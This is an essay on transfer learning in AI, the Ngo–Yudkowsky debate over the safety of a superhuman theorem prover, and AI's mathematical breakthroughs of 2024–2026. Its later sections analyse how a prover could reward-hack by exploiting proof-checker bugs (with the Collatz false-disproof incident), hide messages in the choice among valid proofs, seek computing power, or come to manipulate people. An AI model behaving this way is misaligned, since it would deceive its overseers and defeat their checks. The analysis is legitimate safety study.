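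There is also some evidence of transfer in the other direction. *Nothing from Something* (2026) found that pretraining on language can help small models learn a new mathematical concept, zero, more quickly. The human case also involved transfer from varied life experience to mathematics.

### One factor behind many benchmarks

People sometimes cite correlations between benchmark scores as evidence of general ability. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains how factor analysis, a method from psychological testing, can separate the variation that benchmarks share from the variation specific to each one.

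*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that a single component accounted for 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks covering maths, programming, science and general knowledge. The figure for human intelligence tests is usually 40% to 60%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75%.

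The two percentages are not directly comparable. The study of 19 models used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that varies most between models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that this method also picks up effects of a benchmark's wording or answer format, whereas a factor model can treat them as error.

The research group Epoch AI combines benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical model gives each AI model an ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a steepness, *s*. It chooses these numbers so that the predicted scores fit the real ones as closely as possible:

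predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s* × (*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the steepness is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score about 73%, and one 20 points above about 88%. Because some models have taken more than one benchmark, the index can compare two models that never took the same test. But it assumes a single scale of ability, so a model that is unusually good at maths and poor at programming will fit the formula badly.

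Beyond the common factor, a second component accounted for 7% of the variation among the 19 models, and everything else for 3%. Still, some pairs of tests have little in common. Scores on HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, which tests difficult general knowledge, had a correlation of only 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Some of the correlations in that study rest on as few as five models, so this one may not be reliable.

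A common factor in scores across models does not show that learning one subject helps a model with another. Among schoolchildren, shoe size and reading ability are correlated because both increase with age. Similarly, larger AI models tend to train on more of everything. If each developer built three separate networks, for maths, programming and law, and sold them as one product, a developer with ten times the budget would train all three for ten times as long. Scores in the three subjects would be almost perfectly correlated across products, even though nothing learned in one network could help another.

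Experiments that change one model's training are much better evidence of transfer than benchmark scores from finished models. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, for instance, maths training added 9 points on logic problems, while logic training added 77. Comparing finished models' scores could not have revealed that difference.

### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Reinforcement learning is easiest when a computer can check the work, but many important tasks have no quick test of success. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed this with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei was about 90% confident that AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, but he had a little doubt about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission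 to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel.

Patel thought this doubt suggested a lack of faith in the models' ability to generalise, since humans become good at both kinds of task. Amodei replied that developers already see "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't". If he was wrong, he expected AI to master the checkable tasks and many, but not all, of the others. Patel objected that even software engineering might then be out of reach, because engineers also have to do things like write long memos about their plans. Amodei answered that providing a grand vision is the company's job, though he accepted that engineers write design documents.

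Amodei based his optimism partly on the history of pretraining. As he remembered it, GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction and did not generalise well to other text, while GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the internet and did. He expected reinforcement learning to generalise better too as developers extended it from maths contests to programming and then to many other tasks. Patel asked why companies were building separate training exercises for individual office programs if models could learn as people do. Amodei said the exercises were meant to provide broad data that leads to generalisation, not to cover every skill.

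The writer Zvi Mowshowitz mostly sided with Amodei in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, but added that models do worse on tasks they weren't trained on. He also argued that more tasks are checkable than people might think, because a task that is hard to check as a whole may consist of parts that are easy to check.

Yin and colleagues tested part of this directly by training some copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems with checkable answers and others on open-ended requests, for which a separate model trained on human preferences scored the replies. They then tested the copies on Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended requests, using another language model to compare the copies' replies with those of an older GPT-4 model. Before this training, the model won 26.5% of the comparisons. Maths training raised this to 64.2%, and training on open-ended requests raised it to 79.4%.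 Maths training therefore achieved about 70% of the improvement that training on open-ended requests did, which supports Amodei's claim that a lot carries over.

But training on more checkable questions did not close the gap. A model trained on 46 times as many, from many subjects, won only 65.0% of the comparisons. Training on open-ended requests, however, carried over to maths almost completely. The copy trained on these requests scored 79.2% on MATH500, compared with 79.8% for the copy trained on maths, and was clearly behind only on the hardest competition problems.

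Elicitation could explain much of this too. A base model has had little practice at answering requests, so any training that teaches it to give complete, orderly replies should help it in conversation. A judge can also compare two replies as soon as a model has written them, whereas it could take decades to find out whether a plan for a Mars mission was any good. Transfer to tasks like that is therefore hard to measure.

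## The argument over a superhuman theorem prover

The models in the transfer experiments were small, and none came close to the best human mathematicians. In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about an AI far better than any human at proving theorems, which those experiments could not test. Yudkowsky later asked readers not to summarise the conversation by naming his main idea, because what he talks about depends on what the other person doubts. He preferred summaries that report his replies to particular points. His replies about mathematics include several concessions to Ngo.

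### Ngo's question

Ngo thought that AI might be less dangerous if people used it to solve intellectual problems rather than to achieve outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output has effects in the world, no matter how programmers describe the task in the code's comments. Ngo then asked whether, under Yudkowsky's model of intelligence, an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone.

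Yudkowsky replied that it ruled out very little. He said that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could even build a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5. He worried about what developers would build first, using methods like those of 2021 and with little time to get things right.

Ngo made the question more specific by imagining that developers train an AI to prove the theorems they give it, perhaps by having one system set problems and another solve them. He expected this AI could become far better at this than any human without having goals about the real world. He counted GPT-3 as some evidence, since it could do a range of reasoning tasks without behaving much like an agent. He would have been much less optimistic if language models had needed reinforcement learning in complex environments before they could reason. Developers now use a lot of reinforcement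 learning, but they apply it to models that can already reason to some extent, so this ground for optimism seems weaker than in 2021, though not gone.

Yudkowsky replied that people prove theorems with the same faculties they use to reason about stone handaxes and each other. He said that anyone who knew what those faculties were would find it more plausible that an AI trained to prove theorems could also make tools and manipulate people.

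Ngo had made a claim about the prover's goals, but Yudkowsky replied with one about its abilities. A prover could be able to manipulate people without having any goal that manipulation would serve. Yudkowsky connected the two with his example of the red and blue cars, arguing that building an ability is dangerous because something in the AI's workings might one day direct it to use that ability. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that learning to prove theorems produces goals that manipulation would serve.

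Ngo also gave a reason to expect that it wouldn't. He thought that humans pursue goals because of emotions and reward signals that evolution built into them, and that an AI without these would be much safer but not much worse at recognising patterns. It seemed to him that mathematics depends more on pattern recognition than running a company does. He suggested that people want to take over the world mainly because it resembles things they evolved to do, like taking over a tribe. Yudkowsky said this wasn't the only reason, and Ngo agreed.

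### What Yudkowsky conceded

Yudkowsky accepted more of Ngo's case than short accounts of the debate tend to mention. He said a mathematician that was superhuman at formal proof would plausibly be much easier to build if it was not an agent. It could combine pattern recognition like GPT-3's with an outer framework like AlphaZero's to direct the search, and the framework might be powerful without being able to reflect on itself. He added that reality might turn out differently, but nothing in his model required it to. The later system AlphaProof has roughly this design.

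He also thought the likely successors of 2021's AI systems would be very liable to generalise to taking over the world once they became superhuman enough at almost anything, though with theorem proving this would plausibly happen only at a higher level of ability than with other tasks. Keeping the pattern recognition shallow and the search separate would help, but he warned that this was not a general formula for safety. Tasks that make money, and any he thought could save the world, seemed much more dangerous to him.

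His example of a theorem that a machine might prove in this way was the ABC conjecture. It concerns sums *a* + *b* = *c*, where *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers with no common factor. The product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c* is usually bigger than *c*. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and their product is 210. An exception is 5 + 27 = 32, where the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30. According to the conjecture, large exceptions are rare, in the sense that for any power greater than 1, only a finite number of sums have a *c* that exceeds the product raised to that power.

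Yudkowsky chose the ABC conjecture as a theorem only mildly beyond human reach, and acknowledged that someone might already have proved it. He was not sure that shallow patterns learned through self-play, combined with a very deep search, would be enough to prove it, but he thought it was possible under his model.

Ngo answered that he meant an AI that understands mathematics more deeply than humans do but perhaps understands nothing else, or only a few other sciences. The ABC example therefore leaves much of their disagreement unresolved. Yudkowsky had accepted that a machine might prove a theorem before humans do without understanding mathematics deeply. He could accept this and still think that deep understanding would extend beyond mathematics. His broader remark about formal provers covers superhuman ability in general, but the prover he described there also had shallow, GPT-3-like parts.

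They agreed a little more about less capable systems. Yudkowsky usually treats the difference between the least and most intelligent humans as tiny on the scale of possible minds, but here he thought it mattered. If an AI had the general intelligence of a "village idiot" and had trained only on domains like mathematics, he thought people could probably use some of its outputs without destroying the world. He was more concerned about one at Einstein's level.

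In a later conversation, Ngo predicted that a machine would be able to do mathematics shallowly, as it could Go, though it would need some new techniques. Yudkowsky also sensed that mathematics was shallower than science, but he thought it was probably not as shallow as Go, and pointed out that AI at the time had mastered Go but not mathematics. (AI has since proved some of the most famous open conjectures.) He would have been astonished if AI had found it harder to keep up with the most advanced human mathematics than to develop its own nanotechnology (machines built on the scale of molecules).

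Soares seems to have expected less of a gap. The preface to *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021) quotes him as saying that "good" versions of theorem proving and programming are "a hair's breadth away from full AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities about as broad as a human's). He excluded "bad" versions but did not say what made a version bad, so it is hard to know what result would have counted against him. Ngo expected nearly the opposite. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021), he found it very plausible that AIs could pass for human in conversation on many versions of the Turing test while still being a long way from AGI. He expected this pattern to continue until after AIs were superhuman at proving theorems.

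### What the proofs would be for

Yudkowsky also objected that a superhuman prover would not by itself prevent a catastrophe. He expected that only a few groups would have AGI for the first three months to two years after it was created. After that, too many people would have it, and someone would run a version powerful enough to destroy the world. To prevent this, one of the early groups would have to do something drastic, which he called a pivotal act, with its AI.

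He could not see how proving theorems would save the world. If it could, for example because aliens would trade a safe superintelligence for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, he said he would immediately make that his line of research. He made the same point about the weaker AIs that Ngo described, saying that if a rock could save the world, he could build a very safe rock.

Ngo suggested that AI could make a breakthrough in alignment research. Yudkowsky thought solving alignment was so far from writing formal proofs that a prover's safety would be little evidence about the safety of an AI that did alignment research. Ngo also suggested monitoring every project that might build AGI, so that the United States and China could work on a joint one, and producing evidence that would frighten leaders into slowing development. Yudkowsky replied that countries would not accept monitoring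 strict enough to work, and that persuading leaders to this extent would take superhuman manipulation, one of the worst abilities to try to make safe.

The objection is about whether a prover would be useful enough, so someone could accept it and still agree with Ngo that a prover need not have goals about the world. The objection also depends on forecasts about how fast AI would spread and what governments would do. Ngo thought he, and probably Yudkowsky, had more to contribute on how minds work than on geopolitics.

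A prover could also be useful without saving the world. One reader of the conversation pointed out that researchers tend to avoid ideas that depend on a statement they expect to be hard to prove. With a very strong prover, alignment researchers could explore more of these ideas and check them with little effort.

### Goals inside a proof

When Ngo compared mathematics to pattern recognition, Yudkowsky replied that human mathematics "is very much about goals", because people prove smaller theorems on the way to bigger ones. This is consequentialist reasoning, which means choosing actions by predicting and scoring their results, such as a short proof in mathematics.

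Suppose that √2 is a fraction, *p*/*q*, where *p* and *q* are whole numbers with no common factor greater than 1. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives *p*² = 2*q*², so *p*² is even. Only even numbers have even squares, so *p* is even too and equals 2*r* for some whole number *r*. Then *q*² = 2*r*², so *q* is also even. But then *p* and *q* have 2 as a common factor, which contradicts the assumption, so √2 is not a fraction.

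Showing that *p* is even is a purely mathematical subgoal, since it concerns only a number. A prover in Lean reaches it by applying tactics.

The proof also relies on the lemma that only even numbers have even squares. A lemma is a smaller theorem that helps to prove a bigger one. Choosing a lemma is harder than following a step, because the prover must predict which of endless true statements will be useful. Usefulness still means progress towards the theorem. Human mathematicians may also choose a lemma because they want to write an interesting paper or help a colleague. A prover that scores only for finished proofs has no such reasons, but it could acquire some if developers rewarded it for lemmas that people find interesting, because it would then do better by learning what people like.

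Deciding how to allocate effort could lead a theorem prover outside mathematics more easily than any other part of proving. AlphaProof, for instance, spends most of its search on the branches that look best. This choice is internal to the search, but the computing time comes from physical machines. If each attempt at a theorem has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing a proof, and 1,000 have a 99.996% chance. More computers would therefore help with almost any hard theorem.

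A prover that can only divide up a fixed budget cannot do anything about this. One that could rent servers, or write to the people who control them, would have a reason to affect the world even if its only goal were to find proofs. It would also need to know that servers exist and that more of them would help.

Yudkowsky tried to describe both cases with one general pattern, in which a system searches for an input that leads to a high-scoring result. One function determines the result of each input, and another scores it. In Lean, the input is a series of tactics, the result is whatever remains to be proved, and the score depends on whether anything remains. When the system plans how to obtain servers, the inputs are actions and the results are events. The two searches have the same form, but Lean calculates the result of each tactic exactly, whereas a system acting in the world has to predict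 results from an incomplete model, and a prover may have no such model at all.

### Mathematics compared with science

Ngo had started with proving theorems because it seemed a clearer case, but he wanted to extend the argument to solving scientific problems. Yudkowsky considered science significantly trickier, and together they identified three reasons why.

Ngo guessed that one reason was that humans have to understand and judge scientific results, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. When people decide what counts as good research, a system can score well by doing good research or by learning what impresses them. How persuasive a proof is doesn't affect whether Lean accepts it. In his first reply about mathematics, Yudkowsky had already specified an AI that proved theorems without having to explain them to humans. A prover that also wrote explanations would have to learn something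 about its readers.

Another difference is that science involves hypotheses about the real world, so a system that does science has to model the world in some way. Ngo replied that this is a matter of degree. Some physics equations are hard to tell apart from mathematics problems, and reading a file of results from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, is very different from moving a body around and seeing through its eyes. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would be less dangerous if it only analysed observations it had no part in producing. He thought it would be more dangerous than an AI that did only pure mathematics, and perhaps less dangerous than one that did active science. But he could not think of a pivotal act that needed only this ability.

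He also raised the possibility that mathematics requires something like scientists' ability to infer the hidden causes of what they observe. People seem to use a similar ability when they do mathematics. If nobody can do mathematics without it, a strong prover would already have part of what science needs.

The remaining difference is that scientists often have to design experiments. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. An experiment that gives a positive result 90% of the time if the first is true, and 10% of the time if the second is, provides about 0.53 bits of information on average about which is true. An experiment that gives a positive result half the time either way provides none. To see that the first experiment is worth doing, a scientist has to predict what would happen in the laboratory under each hypothesis. This is a search for actions that have particular effects in the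 world, and planning to take over the world would involve the same kind of search.

Ngo thought this was also a matter of degree, because a scientist needs much less influence over the world than a chief executive does. Yudkowsky replied that the amount of influence mattered less than the abilities needed to have any. Making one mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century, for example, would be nearly as hard as making a hundred million. Ngo still thought an AI could have a shallow understanding of how to cause things, as GPT-3 had a shallow understanding of language. Each point seems right in some cases. Making the first vaccine requires nearly all the knowledge needed to make the rest, but an AI may use only a few memorised rules to choose the next sample to test in an automated laboratory.

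In the later conversation, Yudkowsky listed some things he thought a system would have to do to invent a new science. It would have to abandon generalisations that had worked before, find new ways to represent its questions, and decide which questions to ask, all in fields where practising on a billion simulated examples is too expensive. Mathematicians do many of these things when they invent a new theory, but they don't need expensive experiments, and a program given theorems to prove doesn't have to choose its questions either. Proving stated theorems is therefore a narrower task than making "dramatic progress in mathematics", the phrase in Ngo's original question, and Yudkowsky's clearest concession covers only the narrower task.

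### Training on nothing but mathematics

Some people think a prover would be safe for the simpler reason that training on pure mathematics never rewards modelling anything else. In a chess network scored only on chess, for example, any part that models electricity or the network's owners uses resources without winning more games. Training will therefore tend to remove such a part, and making the network bigger creates no incentive to add one. Similarly, a prover could not deduce from the axioms of arithmetic that a physical world exists.

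This makes it unlikely that training would produce knowledge of the world from nothing, but a prover could still learn about the world from its training data. Exercises in mathematics textbooks mention money, trains, dice and populations, prefaces thank colleagues, and theorems carry people's names. AlphaProof's pretraining also included code, which reveals even more about computers and their users. Developers could delete such clues and replace the names in the code with random labels, or train a prover only on formal statements, as AlphaZero trained only on games against itself.

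A prover can know about the world without having goals in it. Reading about trains gives it no new reason to do anything about them. If the prover's score depends only on the proof, the closed-domain reply is therefore stronger as a claim about what the prover is disposed to do than as a claim about what it knows. The claim about its dispositions is much weaker if people also rate the prover's explanations.

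Selection can produce abilities it never rewarded, which is a harder problem for the reply. Ngo suggested comparing how much extra reward an AI that designs tiny machines would get from modelling humans and from becoming better at design. If modelling humans earned little, training should not produce that ability. Yudkowsky replied that humans can build nuclear power stations even though power stations never helped their ancestors to reproduce. Making handaxes and scheming against each other did help their ancestors to reproduce, and the same genes later allowed people to build power stations. Ngo answered that this happened only because each human generation had to learn so much afresh.

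Yudkowsky's example shows that the rewards in training do not limit what a system can later do. But human ancestors lived among the materials and people they would later have to understand. A pure prover's domain contains neither, so the prover could at most acquire general methods that would work in the world once it had the facts. Needing those facts is some protection if the prover has seen only formal mathematics, but almost none if it is a general-purpose language model that does mathematics, because pretraining has already supplied them.

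### How a prover could do harm

Even a prover that was very good at mathematics and nothing else could cause harm in several ways:

- It could exploit a fault in the checker and produce false proofs.
- People could use its results for harmful purposes.
- It could learn about its surroundings and choose its outputs to influence them.
- Someone could make a small modification that turned it into a more dangerous system.

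People could misuse the prover even if it had no goals or knowledge of the world. Much of modern encryption relies on the assumption that nobody knows a fast way to solve certain mathematical problems, such as splitting a very large number into its prime factors. A proof that a fast method exists might contain the method. More speculatively, solving the mathematics of an open problem in physics could help someone build a weapon. Checking the proofs would not prevent this misuse, because the proofs would be correct.

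To influence its surroundings, a prover would need some information about them, a way to send a message, and a use for influence, such as getting more computing power or easier problems. If people learn only whether the checker accepted a proof, each attempt conveys one bit. A full proof can carry far more. If two tactics worked equally well at each of 50 steps, the prover could write 2⁵⁰ different valid proofs of the same theorem, enough to encode a ten-letter word in a five-bit alphabet. Mathematicians who read proofs for ideas therefore give a prover a wider channel than people who see only the checker's verdict, though this makes little difference if the prover has no reason to send a message.

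Ngo had described a system that finds good plans for imaginary situations and never carries them out. Yudkowsky allowed that it might be somewhat safer than an AI that pursued goals directly, but he thought that only about one line of code separated the two. He argued that if someone described the real situation to the system as though it were imaginary, it would produce plans for the real world without any internal change.

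A theorem prover seems far from acting in the world. Someone could formally describe a warehouse, with an axiom for the effect of each action, and ask for a proof that some series of actions empties the shelves. The proof could contain the plan, but the plan would be only as good as the description, and nobody has anything like a complete formal description of a company or a government. Adapting a prover to plan actions would take a small modification for a warehouse already described this way, but an enormous one for most of the things people worry about.

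### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026 Lean accepted a false proof about the Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes a post-mortem of the incident by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the conjecture, which he had produced with help from AI. The disproof contained no "sorry", the word that marks a gap in a Lean proof. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs.

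The bug involved inductive types, which are definitions that list the ways to build something. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the number after another natural number. In a nested inductive type, the type being defined appears inside another type, as in a tree made from a list of smaller trees. According to Lean's release notes for 28 July 2026, the kernel handled some nested definitions incompletely, so those definitions bypassed the part that checks types. They had "phantom" parameters, which appear in a type's name but not in its data.

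On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement that should be unprovable. Because anything follows from a contradiction, a proof of False can be used to prove any statement, including both the Collatz conjecture and its negation. The Lean team released a fix one hour after he reported the bug.

Lean already had a defence against faulty kernels. Lean's June 2026 presentation described how outsiders write their own checkers, so that a disagreement between two checkers reveals bugs that neither would catch alone. But Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that an independent checker called Nanoda also accepted the false disproof. Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but according to the release notes, Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in Nanoda.

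Adding a second checker works much better against accidents than against someone looking for weaknesses. If each checker misses one accidental error in a thousand, and their faults are unrelated, both will miss the same error only about one time in a million. But someone who knows about a bug in each checker can write one proof that exploits both.

Training could push an AI towards the same trick. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, and a prover that scores whenever the kernel accepts its work would score as highly for an accepted false proof as for a real one. The closed-domain reply fails here because the training rewards satisfying the checker. The prover would not need to know anything about people or the physical world, but it would need enough access to Lean. The release notes attribute the attack to a malicious "meta program", which is code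 that generates parts of a proof, and a prover limited to ordinary tactics might be unable to run one.

According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), Kumar found the bug used in the Collatz disproof and knowingly exploited it to publicise his company, which uses Candle, a checker that has itself been formally verified. Anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Anthropic's Claude, could tell that it was a cheat. The post is about a wager on whether reviewers will keep catching such proofs, with one side claiming that within a year a false proof of this kind will get past both AI and humans. A false theorem would mostly be a problem for mathematicians, but a false Lean proof that a piece of software was secure could do much more harm if people relied on it.

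AI is also helping to find these bugs before anyone abuses them. Patrick Hulin found a different kernel fault with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean announced the fix in its release notes for 22 July 2026, three days before Kumar published his disproof. Unlike Kumar's, that fault did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean recommends for checking proofs that may be dishonest. Lean's release notes for September 2026 list three more faults that testers found by using AI to attack the kernel, along with extra checks to make it harder to exploit.

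## What AI's mathematical results of 2024 to 2026 show

In 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about a machine that nobody had built. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, so we can now look at what kind of systems these are and what else they can do.

### From contest problems to open ones

AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which matched a silver medallist at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, were close to the prover Ngo had imagined. Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, told Patel in 2026 that the geometry problem took nineteen seconds and that the solver used brute force. Two of that year's six problems were in combinatorics, where AI struggled. Sanderson thinks the systems would have won gold if the exam had included more geometry.

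A year later, general-purpose language models solved five of the six problems, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*. The models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI read the questions and wrote their proofs in English, without using Lean.

Open research problems are harder to prepare for than olympiad problems, which all have known solutions. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to write and rewrite programs, and an automatic test scores what they find. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians had tried it on 67 problems by late May 2025. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on eight. Although one of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, noted that an expert in the right area might have found any one of these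 results, few experts work in so many areas.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* dates a language model's first solution of a fairly famous open problem to May 2026, when OpenAI announced a result on the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable model to refute the Jacobian conjecture, which had stood for almost 90 years. The conjecture held that functions of a certain type can always be reversed, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was not impressed, saying that there are a great many polynomials to check, which is hard for people but not for machines.

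According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by djbinder, most of AI's results are not counterexamples, which weakens this objection. The analysis ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The analysis also counted 32 of the top 100 problems as resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

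### OpenAI's agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced a proof that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In the proof, a vortex spirals inwards, getting longer, thinner and faster while its energy stays finite.

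The proof came from an internal model that was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model at the time. It ran as a group of roughly 10,000 agents that could exchange messages, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it. OpenAI mentions no special training in fluid mechanics, and it had also set the same model to work on all the other open Millennium problems.

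OpenAI's staff contributed direction more than mathematics. They gave some groups of agents a version of the problem to prove and others a version to disprove. They also tried the agents on easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved one, about frictionless fluids, in around 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems and gave them that solution to build on. Later they used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents autonomous but also describes them as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, and both descriptions seem fair.

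Scientific American explains that two mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, had already seen a way to make the equations break down using a part of them that others often overlooked. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up this approach with the help of Anthropic's models, and after about a year, in August 2026, they had a proof for the frictionless case. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before its release, but it started its own effort after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Such a rumour contains no mathematics, but it can help people decide where to use their computing power.

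The company's next release involved much less steering. On 6 October it published solutions to 372 of the about 4,000 problems it had given its agents, or about 9%. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that each solution took, on average, as much computing power as about three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models. A single model produced all the solutions, mostly from one standard prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The prompt included an instruction to solve the problem fully even if it was "open".

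Only 127 of the solutions came with Lean proofs. In *Slopocalypse*, a blog post about the release, Peter Woit complained that some of the proofs were wrong and that the papers were a mess. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, and none of those three had a Lean proof. It did not publish a list of the problems its agents had failed to solve, which would have helped show where the model was weak.

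### Two proofs in November

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Suppose a quantum computer can answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of bits by reading the string *Q* times. The conjecture implies that an ordinary computer can answer the same question for most strings without exponentially more reads. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, 2026) gives a limit on the ordinary computer's reads proportional to *Q*⁶, which grows far more slowly than an exponential. Doubling *Q* multiplies this limit by 64.

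*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) is unusually clear about who did what in the original proof. David Turturean, of the start-up Physical Superintelligence, chose the problem and developed the software that organised the work. Within that software, many copies of a non-public Anthropic model searched for existing ideas, proposed new ones, tested combinations and supervised each other. AI produced all the mathematical statements. Lean's kernel checked a formal version of the proof, and a model drafted the paper, which Turturean edited. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* identifies the Anthropic model as an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model that the company was about to release.

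Mathematicians soon understood the proof. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, reorganised it into four main steps with the help of Anthropic's public models. The shorter proof by Huffstutler and colleagues, also dated 10 November, borrows only a special case of one inequality from Turturean's. If the original had come only from a huge search that happened to succeed, it probably wouldn't have contained an idea that people could reuse so quickly.

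The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function (an input for which the function equals zero) has a real part of exactly 1/2, except the zeros at the negative even numbers. The zeros are closely connected to how prime numbers are spread out. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that an unreleased Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had raised the minimum share of zeros known to obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. OpenAI's October release included the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that rules out zeros in a strip of fixed width. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, had never expected to see even that proved in his lifetime.

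Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. He had worked with an internal version of Claude and contributed more of the mathematics than Turturean had. In a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge explains that he was trying to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and that he found the right place to try this on the real problem. Claude then moved well ahead of him, making dozens of advances. Some of these went beyond Alpöge's own command of the mathematics, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

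The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, too long to check by eye. Two Lean organisations certified it the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their statement, which lists several independent checkers, including two that have been formally proven unable to accept an incorrect proof. The organisations also ran the checks on an exported copy that could not execute any malicious code from the original files. These were sensible precautions, given the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture four months earlier. Separate tools confirmed that the theorem in the file was the Riemann hypothesis and not something easier with the same name. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was excited by the result but noted that no human fully understands the proof yet.

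### How general the systems are

The 2024 systems could only do mathematics, while the landmark results of 2026 came from general-purpose models or internal models from the same families. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* describes ten results from an internal version of Astra, including a proof that "non-sofic" groups exist, which was a central open question in group theory. Once this was known to be possible, the public models Sol and Fable also proved that such groups exist, in their normal chat windows.

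Late in November, a student in France launched Left to Solve, a website where anyone can put a coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex to work on open problems. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* explains that the proof assistant Lean checks the answers, but many of the problems are minor questions about number sequences. Some agents gave valid proofs of the wrong statement because someone had translated the problem into Lean incorrectly. Even so, people normally use these agents to write software.

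OpenAI does not say what share of its Navier–Stokes model's training was mathematics, so the controlled experiments are better evidence about transfer than this result.

The models also had a lot of help from Turturean's harness, OpenAI's thousands of communicating agents and Lean. *Dumbo Could Already Fly*, a May 2026 essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, raises a similar doubt about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws. Hardly anyone had spent serious resources looking for such flaws, so, according to the essay, gains in intelligence can't be separated from the effect of Anthropic's money, talent and computing power.

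How far that applies to mathematics depends on the result. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem wrote about 130 billion tokens, a very large effort. But the tokens needed to find Astra's ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total at Sol's public price, and the October solutions took a few hours each. Mathematicians had spent far more effort on many of these problems. The low figures leave out failed attempts, though. OpenAI tried other major problems with Astra without success, and around nine in ten of the October problems led to no published solution.

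### The same models outside mathematics

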